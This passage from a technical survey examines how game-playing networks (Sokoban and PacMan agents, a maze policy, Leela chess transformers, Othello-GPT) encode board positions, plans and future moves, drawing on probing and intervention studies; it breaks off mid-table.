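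Interventions on the ResNet needed vectors four times as strong. They worked very well in the first layer, although the probes were more accurate in later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that a rough early plan may be easier to redirect than a finished one. The ResNet results show that a layout tied to grid positions doesn't require recurrence. They don't show what would happen without a grid, because the ResNet keeps an 8-by-8 grid throughout.

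The Mini PacMan agent also uses the DRC(3,3) design. It moves through a 13-by-13 maze, eating food and avoiding ghosts that chase it. Bush and colleagues first looked for agent approach direction and found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they had more success probing for whether the agent will visit a square in the next 16 steps and which direction it will be moving when it does. One-site probes could predict the visits, and 3-by-3 probes did only slightly better, but the 3-by-3 probes were much better at predicting the directions.

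Each site may record only whether the agent will visit, with the wider probe working out the direction from neighbouring sites, or the agent may spread the direction itself over several sites. Bush and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct. The first requires more than yes-or-no marks, because a row of marked squares looks the same whether the agent will cross it from the left or from the right. The marks would have to differ, for example by being stronger on the squares the agent will reach sooner.

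These are preliminary results for facts chosen after the first attempt failed, and the scores were fairly low. The results still suggest that a DRC's design doesn't force it to encode directions at single squares. In Sokoban, the agent seems to have learned that arrangement.

### Plans in single channels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of intervention than handmade levels provide. They trained a DRC(3,3) on 10-by-10 boards and probed it on the hardest standard levels, where greedy play tends to fail. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes up to 50 steps ahead. To intervene, they set the probe's score for a chosen direction to a fixed level and the scores for the other directions to zero.

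This changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when all three alternative directions were tried and any one working counted as a success. This second measure allows for the agent's refusal to push a box where it would get stuck. On the same two measures, the rates for changing the agent's own direction were only 7% and 21%. On these levels, the box paths look like the main plan, with the agent's walking route following from them.

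A probe combines all the channels at a site, so it can't show whether the plan has a simpler form. Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the same agent in 2025 and inspected its 96 output channels one by one. They labelled 59 of them *path channels*: 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements, and 29 that combine several directions. A box channel for "right", for example, is active on squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight concern the next move, and 21 are channels that nobody could interpret.

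Single channels might be expected to be meaningful here because the gates multiply channel by channel, so a fact with its own channel is easier to keep or erase than a fact spread over many. However, the labels are rough. A regression on the board's contents and future moves predicted the box channels with an average correlation of 0.66, but the correlation was 0.48 for the combined path channels, not much better than the 0.40 for unlabeled channels.

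Some channels represent moves in roughly the next ten steps, and others represent moves about ten to 50 steps ahead. This separation lets the network represent two pushes across the same square at different times, which would be a problem for a single map of the plan. If the agent will push one box right across a square and later push another down across it, the short-term "right" channel holds the first push and the long-term "down" channel holds the second. Once the first push is over, the "right" channel stops blocking the short-term "down" channel, and the second push moves there.

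To test whether the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' stored values and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes the channels' memory but leaves them working. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels carry most of the memory that difficult levels require.

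They then edited channels directly and measured how often they could make the agent take a different action of their choice.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes are worse tools for intervention because they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent results support this. For boxes, the channels' advantage over the probe is less than four points, with margins of error of more than two points on each side, so the box probe was already close to what the network uses. The agent channels score low partly because the test included situations where the agent is pushing a box, and these channels affect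 the next action only when it isn't.

The path channels mark the square where a move starts, while agent approach direction marks the square where it ends. The same step can therefore be assigned to either of two neighbouring squares, so some apparent misalignment could come from this difference in labelling. The difference can't explain the constant offsets in this agent, because they mostly point up or left regardless of the direction a channel represents.

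### Extending, blocking and pruning a path

Because individual channels represent the plan, the kernels connecting them can be read as rules for building it. Filters on the input first activate a few squares beside each box and target. Other kernels then extend the plan from these squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

In a simplified example, a row of nine squares has a box on square 2 and a target on square 8. The right-push channel starts with a 1 at square 2, where the first push starts, and a 1 at square 7, from which the last push moves the box onto the target. At each step, every square adds its neighbours' values to its own, and the total can't go below 0 or above 1. The square just behind the box and the target square also receive −1.

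```
start     0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0
step 1    0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0
step 2    0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0
```

The path is complete after two steps, whereas growth from the box alone would take five. Without the negative inputs, the path would continue past the target. The real network has separate kernels for the two directions of growth, and weaker kernels that turn a corner by passing activity from one directional channel to another. Together, these kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned *transition model*, a set of rules for how actions change the world.

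In a harder case, on a 20-by-20 level, a path grew backwards from the target, up a corridor, in a channel for downward pushes. At a junction it could go straight on or turn. The kernels that extend a path straight have larger weights than those that turn it, so the straight branch became stronger. Channels for different directions also inhibit one another at the same square, which let the stronger branch suppress the turn.

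The straight branch reached a wall, turned a corner into a channel for pushes to the right, and ran into another wall. The gate o was strongly negative at that second wall, which made the output there negative. The forward kernel, which normally extends paths from boxes, carried the negative value back along the path. The straight branch weakened at the junction, and the branch that turned there replaced it. The new path then met the one growing from the box, completing the plan for the level.

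To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near the wall positive. The network's planned path then went straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative value. The edit prevented the collapse 85% of the time in long-term channels but only 49% of the time in short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values. Pruning by negative values is therefore well supported for distant plans but only partly explains what happens to imminent ones.

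The mechanism does not measure a path's length directly. It usually selects shorter paths because they join up sooner. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly finished paths, each two squares short of the target, it selected the path of length 13 over the one of length 7.

### Boards larger than the training boards

Convolutional layers can run on a grid of any size, but the fully connected layer that picks the agent's move requires a fixed size. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with small probes applied at every square and pooled the results to pick a move. The replacement chose the same move as the original layer 78% of the time in medium-difficulty levels. With no further training of its recurrent core, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than ten squares in both width and height, compared with 221 of 486 levels that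 fitted within 10 by 10.

It also failed on some simple mazes. It could follow a long zig-zag corridor on boards up to 15 by 15, but not on larger ones, even with extra time to compute. The 2025 analysis traced this failure to the path channels. On a 40-by-40 version of the level with the blocked path, activity in these channels faded before a path had grown more than 10 to 15 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues made the paths last longer by scaling up the recurrent kernels that update the memory by a constant factor. According to their appendix, a factor of 1.2 was enough for zig-zags of up to 25 by 25 and for the 40-by-40 level. Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but 1.2 is more credible because the appendix also includes a 40-by-40 run at 1.4 in which the plan gets stuck in a loop and the rest of the activity becomes chaotic. Whichever factor is correct, the grid could already hold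 a plan of that length, and the limit came from the strength of weights learned on small boards.

### What the design supplies and what training adds

The design supplies the grid and the shared weights, so the agent has to learn a rule for extending a path just once, rather than separately for each square. The design does not make a channel stand for "push left", make pushes cancel each other at a square, or give distant plans their own channels.

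The inhibition between directions developed during training, while the architecture stayed the same. Taufeeque and colleagues followed it through two billion training steps. For the first ten million, the relevant weights were close to zero and, if anything, had the wrong signs. The full pattern was in place by 19 million steps and only grew stronger afterwards.

Four more agents, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same inhibition. Agents with this design therefore learn the solution consistently, but all five use 3-by-3 kernels, which favour plans that grow one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues say that a transformer or a recurrent network without a grid might learn something different.

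The channels that repeat the next move at every square are not image-like, but the agent depends on them, and edits to them succeeded more often than any other edits. The agent fills these channels by reducing a plan spread over many squares to one move. Four other channels, one per direction, first pick out the planned step at the agent's own square. Pooling then copies the result across the board as input to the fully connected layer.

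### Cheese channels in a maze network

The Sokoban plans describe events that the input doesn't show. A convolutional network needs much less learning to mark the place of a goal that is visible in the input. The best-known example comes from an earlier paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

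About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of values. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 whose positive activations track the cheese's location. The largest mazes are 25 by 25, so a position in a channel doesn't correspond to exactly one maze square. The channels represent the maze more coarsely, and matching a position to its place in the maze requires rescaling the coordinates.

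To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the activations in all 11 with activations from a different maze. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely action at a key junction in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

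The gap between the two figures shows that the cheese's position matters, and the 11% shows that the channels also carry something else. The 40% is harder to judge on its own because even a perfect swap would often leave the action unchanged. Two cheese positions may lie down the same corridor, and in some mazes the agent goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is.

Mini and colleagues also changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one site in one cheese channel to a large positive value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so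 the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

Translation equivariance explains much of the image-like layout of these channels. The network had to learn a filter that responds to cheese, preserve the filter's output through several layers and connect it to the agent's movements, but it didn't have to learn where in the grid to put the result.

The agent's behaviour also hints at the geometry it uses. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese, and were right 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese improved the predictions even after accounting for the number of steps along the corridors. That fits a map-like encoding of either kind better than a relational code, but the geometry may simply come from the network's input, which was itself a picture.

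## Transformers with one token for each square of the board

A transformer with one token per square shares its weights across the board but has no local connectivity, so it helps show whether an image-like layout needs both properties. Chess is the main case because Leela Chess Zero's networks, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, now include transformers of this kind, and several groups have studied their internals.

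### Self-attention without positions

In self-attention, each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, including itself. If x(i) is the vector of token i and d is its length, the layer computes:

```
e(i,j) = ( x(i)·WQ ) · ( x(j)·WK ) / √d
α(i,j) = exp e(i,j) / Σ exp e(i,k)        (sum over all tokens k)
z(i)   = Σ α(i,j) · x(j)·WV               (sum over all tokens j)
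```

The learned matrices WQ, WK and WV are the same for every token. The score e(i,j) measures how well the *query* of token i matches the *key* of token j. The second line (the *softmax*) turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the third uses these weights to average the tokens' *values*. A layer runs several such *heads* in parallel and adds their combined output to the residual stream. A small *feed-forward* network, also the same for every token, then processes each token separately.

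Nothing in these formulas refers to where a token belongs. Suppose we shuffle the board so that token i now holds what token π(i) held before:

```
e'(i,j) = e( π(i), π(j) )
α'(i,j) = α( π(i), π(j) )
z'(i)   = Σ α( π(i), π(j) ) · x( π(j) )·WV = z( π(i) )
```

If the input tokens are shuffled, self-attention without position information produces the same outputs in the shuffled order, because it sums over every token regardless of order. The feed-forward network also has this property, since it processes each token separately. Attention has it for all 64! rearrangements of a chessboard's squares, while a convolutional layer has it only for shifts.

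A transformer with one token per square has to get the grid from a position encoding. Without one, tokens with the same content have the same output. At the start of a chess game, all 32 empty squares would have identical vectors in every layer. If the network scored each move from the vectors of the two squares involved, the knight's move from g1 to f3 would get the same score as an impossible move from g1 to a6.

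### Three ways to encode position

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compared three encodings in a small network of about 6 million parameters. The last column shows how often the network's first choice matched the target move in held-out games.

| Encoding | What it adds | Geometry it supplies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A learned vector for each square, added to its token | A label for each square | 57.4% |
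| Relative bias | A learned number for each displacement, added to the score e(i,j) | Which pairs of squares have the same displacement | 58.2% |
| Pairwise vectors | Learned vectors for pairs of squares, added to the queries, keys and values | Which two squares make up each pair | 59.3% |

The relative bias comes closest to convolution. Two squares can differ by −7 to 7 columns and −7 to 7 rows, so each head has 15 × 15 = 225 bias values, which it applies across the whole board like a convolution kernel large enough to cover it. The absolute encoding doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours, yet the network that used it scored less than two points below the best one. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that doubling the network's size would add about 1.5 points. Training can evidently recover most of the geometry, and a better encoding reduces the capacity needed to do so.

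### Piece movement and nearness

The relations that matter in chess often have little to do with distance. A knight on a1 can reach b3 in one move but needs four to reach the adjacent square b2. A bishop on a1 can reach h8 in one move on an open board but can never reach a2, which is also adjacent.

Many position encodings weaken attention as the distance between tokens grows. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that when the 64 squares are arranged in a single line, such an encoding weakens attention most between two opposite corners, even though they share a main diagonal.

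Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network whose encoding was designed for chess. Each square's token receives 64 binary numbers, which mark the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. For a1, the entry for a8 is 1, but the entry for d2, which is much nearer, is 0. On an empty board, the list for a1 has 23 ones and the list for d4 has 35. This edge list gives the network a relational code of the board without coordinates. Jenner and colleagues doubt that the exact encoding matters much, because the network passes the list through a learned linear map before the first layer.

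The trained networks' attention patterns also follow piece movement. In a 243-million-parameter network, Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads gave high weight to the squares a particular piece could reach from the querying square. These patterns hardly changed from one position to another, even when that piece was no longer on the board. The distance between squares had little effect. Other heads focused on the opponent's queen, squares of the same colour, or pieces that could move to the querying square. Heads of the last kind appeared only in the second half of the network, probably because they depend on information that earlier layers collect.

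Jenner and colleagues used a stricter count. They inspected attention patterns and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, which together make up a little over a fifth of the 360 heads in their network. These heads were spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

### Geometric Attention Bias

A relation between two squares can also depend on the rest of the position. Distant squares, for example, have weaker connections when blocked pawns close the board. Monroe and colleagues therefore compute a new position bias for every position, using a module they call Geometric Attention Bias, or GAB. In their models of 23 million and 79 million parameters it works as follows:

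1. A linear layer reduces each token's vector to 32 numbers.
2. The module joins these 64 short vectors into one vector of 2,048 numbers, and another layer compresses it to 128. This is a summary of the whole board.
3. A further layer turns the summary into 128 mixing weights for each head.
4. The model stores 128 templates. Each is a 64-by-64 table with a number for every ordered pair of squares, and each head adds up the templates in proportion to its mixing weights.
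5. The head adds the resulting table to its scores before the softmax.

With m(k) for the mixing weights and T(k) for the templates, the score becomes:

```
e(i,j) = ( x(i)·WQ ) · ( x(j)·WK ) / √d  +  Σ m(k) · T(k)(i,j)
```

If one template favoured rook moves and another favoured king moves, a head could switch from the first to the second by changing two mixing weights. Monroe and colleagues show a head that does something similar, with a bias that covers a wide range of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes essentially the same module, called smolgen, and claims that it makes a network play as if it were 50% larger but reduces its speed by 10%.

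Despite its name, GAB has very little geometry built in. It has no built-in preference for nearby squares and doesn't treat equal displacements alike. Its templates don't share weights across the board, so a head that favours knight's moves needs separate numbers for g1 to f3 and b1 to c3, and these have to be made to agree through training. Each template has 4,096 numbers, as many as a fully connected layer needs to link two 8-by-8 channels.

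Monroe and colleagues tested GAB by training small networks on games Leela played against itself. Ratings are given in Elo, the chess rating scale, relative to the absolute encoding, which is set to 0.

| Encoding | Parameters | Move accuracy | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 million | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 |
| Relative bias | 3.67 million | 57.5% | 63.2% | 40 |
| GAB | 4.01 million | 58.5% | 64.2% | 83 |
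| GAB, smaller network | 2.51 million | 57.0% | 61.5% | −4 |

The smaller GAB network roughly matches the absolute encoding with 68% of the parameters and 62% of the computation. GAB clearly beats the relative bias in move accuracy and Elo, but its advantage in puzzles is within the margin of error. When Monroe and colleagues trained networks to predict the moves of human players, GAB reached 55.4% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for the absolute encoding and 54.6% for the relative bias. Sharing weights between equal displacements therefore made no difference on that task.

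The full-size GAB network, with 191 million parameters, had a rating of 2,374 when it chose moves without search. A convolutional network with 195 million parameters, trained by the Leela project, reached 2,096. Differences in training may explain part of the gap.

The final scores are a sum of two parts, so Monroe and colleagues could examine each part's contribution. They took 30,000 positions from human games and compared rows of the attention tables. Each row shows how strongly one querying square favours each of the 64 squares.

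| Average correlation between rows | GAB | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same querying square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different querying squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

GAB depends mainly on the querying square and changes only moderately from one chess position to another, whereas the dot product depends mainly on the position and favours much the same squares wherever the query comes from. In one example, the query comes from a white rook on c1. The dot product favours important pieces all over the board, GAB favours squares a rook's move away, and together they single out a pinned black knight on c5.

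A single knight rule applied from b1 and from g6 would pick out different squares and produce rows with little in common. The correlation of 0.005 therefore doesn't mean that each square follows its own rule.

### What ties a token to its square

In the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, each square has its own token with 768 activations in every layer, much as each square in a convolutional network has a site with several channels. The input puts a square's contents in that square's token, and the residual stream keeps them there unless a layer cancels them. Leela scores a move from the final vectors of only two tokens, those for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

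The architecture doesn't force the middle layers to keep each square's information in its own token. If an attention head puts all its weight on token s, then z(i) = x(s)·WV for every i, and the whole board receives a copy of one square's content in a single layer. With 3-by-3 kernels, this would take seven layers. If information does stay with its square in a transformer, this is due more to training than it would be in a convolutional network.

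Some designs have separate tokens for global facts. *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) trained a vision transformer to play Othello, Gomoku and Connect 4. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and makes each patch a token. For Othello and Gomoku, the network has one token per cell and rescales its learned position vectors to fit the size of the board. It also has three tokens that belong to no cell, and it estimates who is winning from one of them. The chess networks in this section have only their 64 square tokens, so those tokens have to hold global facts as well as local ones.

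### Future moves at particular squares

Jenner and colleagues tested where Leela stores information about moves it has yet to make. They used 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each has a best line of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately, so the third move is the solver's second. Because Leela scores a move using the squares where it starts and ends, they guessed it would also store information about future moves at those moves' squares.

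Their main method was *activation patching*, the kind of swap that Mini and colleagues made in the cheese channels of their maze network. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the best move for a reason the weaker network mostly missed. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced one token's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela then gave the best move a much lower probability, that token must have held information the network needed.

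In the early layers, the square that Jenner and colleagues had altered mattered most. The third move's landing square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square replaced it in the late layers. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor a landing square of the first or third move averaged 0.55. This is a stricter test of location than the one Bush and colleagues ran on their Sokoban agent, because it compares the expected square with the rest of the board. Patching other squares still had some effect, so the storage isn't perfectly local.

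In one head of layer 12, the token at the first move's landing square often attends strongly to the token at the third move's landing square. Setting this one attention weight to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This typically reduced the log odds more than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Jenner and colleagues also blocked attention from the third move's landing square in the heads that matched the moving piece. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Doing the same in heads for other pieces had little effect. The rook's future position is therefore stored at a square, while the squares it would attack from there depend on the attention pattern.

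Even their probe was relational. It compared the vector of each candidate square y with the vector of t, the first move's landing square, using two learned matrices:

```
score(y) = ( U·h(y) ) · ( V·h(t) )
```

After layer 12, the probe gave its highest score to the correct landing square for the third move 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined, so this link may be specific to sacrifices. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found look-ahead of up to seven moves and evidence that the network evaluates several lines of play, but also found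 that its behaviour varies greatly with the position.

### When the network discards the right move

The same network sometimes finds a winning move in its middle layers and then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, discovered this by applying the output stage to all 64 tokens after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. Every layer produced recognisable chess preferences, such as greedy captures in early layers and checks in later ones. The tokens therefore hold information about their squares in a form that the output stage can partly use at every depth, though in the first two-thirds of the network the ranking of moves has almost nothing in common with the final one.

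Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the three tests on them. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing the single attention weight in layer 12 did more damage than removing all the others. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network still represented the future move at its square, and the attention pattern still contained the link, so the failure had to come later.

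In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still the first choice after the last attention step. The final feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, then demoted it. So the tokens for the squares involved must already have contained the information used to demote the move, probably including facts about the wider board.

Sandmann and colleagues think the cause is a learned bias toward safe play, since 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. When they altered the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The intervention supports their explanation but doesn't show how the tokens encode the bias.

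### Features at squares and links between them

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of information throughout BT4, a newer Leela model. For its feed-forward and attention layers, they trained simpler substitutes in which only a few *features* are active at any square. Each feature has a strength at each square, and those in the attention substitutes also come with a list of the squares that contributed to them.

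One feed-forward feature is active on exactly the squares that hold an enemy knight. One attention feature is active on squares that the player's own knight can reach, and the contribution comes from the knight's square. This attention feature was active only in cases that fit the description, but in only 61% of them.

Lin and colleagues traced these features in a position where White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. The move works because a white bishop on d3 protects h7. Three attention features at h7 received contributions from d3, and blocking those contributions lowered the probability of the winning move from 28.8% to 23.4%. The researchers attribute the small size of the drop to similar features in other layers.

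Lin and colleagues then changed the content of a square. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and in this position it was active at g7 but not at h7. When they copied its activation from g7's token to h7's, the probability of the queen capture fell to 9.3%, as it should if the rook defended h7. This is close to an ideal test of an image-like layout, because the same activation means something different in another square's units. They report the result for only one position, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how reliable it is.

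A square's token can also encode how that square relates to others. Monroe and colleagues extracted features from a middle layer of their network and could describe 18 of the first 20. One of these represented an enemy knight attacked by one bishop and defended by another, and another represented a square from which a knight could give check. The attention heads compare squares, and later layers can then use the result as information about a single square.

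In BT4's last layer, Lin and colleagues found one feature that is active on every square when the network predicts a win and another that does the same when it predicts a loss. These features resemble the channels in the Sokoban agent that repeat the next move across the whole board. Information about the chosen move, however, becomes more concentrated on the move's two squares. Over 1,000 positions, the share of features' influence that came from those squares rose with depth and was close to 1 by the last layer.

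The output stages plausibly explain both patterns. Leela scores a move from two tokens but estimates the result of the game from all 64, so training may concentrate information about the move at two squares and spread information about the result across the board. In the middle layers, where neither output stage applies directly, a move depends on features at many squares.

### A layout without built-in neighbours

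These networks have an image-like layout without convolution, since most of the information about a square is in that square's token. The relations between squares are in the attention tables, which each head recomputes in every layer. The token vectors might also contain coordinates, but the heads whose attention follows piece movement aren't evidence either way, because a learned table of square pairs can produce a knight-move pattern with or without coordinates.

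The layout also lacks the built-in neighbours of a convolutional grid. A trained Leela network would play exactly the same chess if we renumbered its squares in any order and reordered the position encoding, attention biases and list of moves to match. Researchers choose to arrange the 64 tokens as an 8-by-8 picture when they display them. Inside the network, a knight head links a1 closely to b3 and a bishop head links it closely to h8, but neither links it closely to a2, the square next to it on the board.

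## Transformers that read a game as a list of moves

The chess networks in the previous section receive the board as input, with a token for each square. A transformer that reads only the moves of a game has a token for each move instead, and the vector at the latest move has to hold whatever the network encodes about the whole board. Othello is the standard test case. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to find out whether a model that only learns to continue sequences also encodes the process that generates them.

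### Othello-GPT

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8-by-8 board. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of their own. The trapped discs change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The tokens start with random vectors, so before training, the vector for C4 is no closer to that of its neighbour B4 than to that of H8. The position encoding marks a move's place in the game, not on the board. The network takes the moves so far and gives a probability for each possible next move.

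Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the test games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained linear probes to classify each board square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

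To test whether the network uses this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. The network's predicted moves then averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

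The linear probes failed because their labels were black, white and empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, compared with about 75% for the original labels.

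A small calculation shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear test for black would need a weighted sum, a·m + b·t + c, that is positive when they are equal and negative when they differ:

```
 a + b + c > 0     and    -a - b + c > 0     so c > 0
 a - b + c < 0     and    -a + b + c < 0     so c < 0
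```

No such sum exists, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t as required, so the two teams' results are compatible.

The linear encoding also allows simpler interventions. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding one probe direction to the activations in every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, while erasing a disc left 0.02.

The network can encode which squares are occupied without learning the board's geometry, because each move specifies the square it fills. In the first layer, attention heads copy information about which moves have been made to the latest token. The vector they write for a move points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. After this attention step, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Encoding who owns each square is harder,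 because the network has to learn from the games which squares lie in line between two others.

### What 64 separate probes leave out

A linear probe for the board consists of 64 independent classifiers, one per square. Shuffling the names of the squares, so that the classifier for A1 becomes the classifier for F6, for example, would not change any classifier's weights or accuracy. The probe could be just as accurate if the squares were 64 unrelated switches. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations encode the contents of the squares, but not that they arrange the squares in a plane.

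Evidence of a plane has to come from how the vectors for different squares relate. Li and colleagues reduced their probes' vectors to three dimensions and drew lines between neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the result looked somewhat like a bent grid. The untrained network also produced a grid, though a jumbled one, even though its move vectors were random. That grid probably came from the games used to train the probes. Neighbouring squares tend to fill at similar times, so evidence about one helps to predict the other. A grid in the probe weights is therefore weak evidence without a baseline.

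The rules don't require the network to encode the board as a plane either. To find legal moves and trapped discs, it needs to encode which squares follow a given square in each of eight directions. A relational code that lists labelled links between squares would be enough.

### Tensor-product probes

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for structure that the 64 classifiers share. Their probe is a role-filler code in reverse. It first turns the activation vector h into a small table B, the *binding matrix*, and then scores every pairing of a square s with a content c, which they call a colour:

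```
B = M(h)                        (52 rows, 2 columns)
score(s,c) = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)
```

M is a learned linear map, r(s) is a vector of 52 numbers for the square, and f(c) is a vector of two numbers for the colour. The squares use 64 × 52 parameters, the colours use 3 × 2, and M uses 52 × 2 × 512, for a total of 56,582. The equally accurate linear probe uses 98,304. In the learned colour vectors, one axis separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the two players' discs.

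A second version gives each row i and each column j its own vector, u(i) and v(j), with eight numbers each:

```
T = M(h)                        (8 × 8 × 2 numbers)
score(i,j,c) = Σ T(a,b,k) · u(i)[a] · v(j)[b] · f(c)[k]      (sum over a, b and k)
```

This *trilinear* probe also does well, which might suggest that the network encodes rows and columns separately. But a probe of this size can copy any set of 64 linear classifiers. Let u(i) have a 1 in slot i and zeros elsewhere, and build v(j) the same way. The score then depends only on the two numbers T(i,j,1) and T(i,j,2). If w(c) is the linear classifier's vector for content c on that square, choose:

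```
f(empty) = (1, 0)     f(mine) = (0, 1)     f(yours) = (0, 0)

T(i,j,1) = ( w(empty) - w(yours) ) · h
T(i,j,2) = ( w(mine)  - w(yours) ) · h
```

The three scores are now the linear classifier's scores minus its score for "yours". Since only the differences between the scores matter, the predictions are identical. The construction would work just as well if we placed the 64 squares at random in an 8-by-8 table, so the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the network encodes rows and columns.

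Lee and colleagues explain this equivalence in an appendix. They also found that the learned row vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so the first row was no closer to the second than to the eighth. The successful interventions don't help here, because swapping a filler adds r(s)(f(new) − f(old))ᵀ to the binding matrix, and with a full-sized probe this is just an edit along the ordinary linear directions, written in different notation.

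Only the smaller probes can provide evidence of shared structure. With 52 numbers per square, the 64 square vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Lee and colleagues compared this probe with a standard compression of the linear probe, which keeps only the k most important directions in the linear probe's weights. At k = 80, the two have about the same number of parameters, but the compressed probe's accuracy is 85%. It needs k = 120 to reach 99%.

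The result supports shared structure, but the comparison gives the tensor-product probe an advantage. That probe learned its weights by predicting boards, whereas the compression preserves the old weights as closely as possible, whether or not they matter for the predictions. The tensor-product probe also reads 52 × 2 = 104 directions in activation space, so the difference in directions is 104 against 120.

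### The geometry of the square vectors

The square vectors of the 52-dimensional probe do reflect the board's layout. For each square with k neighbours, Lee and colleagues found the k most similar vectors. About 60% of these belonged to the square's neighbours, and most of the rest to other squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

They also grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by the number of rows and columns between them, then measured how much of the variation in similarity these gaps explained. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on two artificial data sets.

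| What the probe learned from | Variation explained by row and column gaps |
|---|---|
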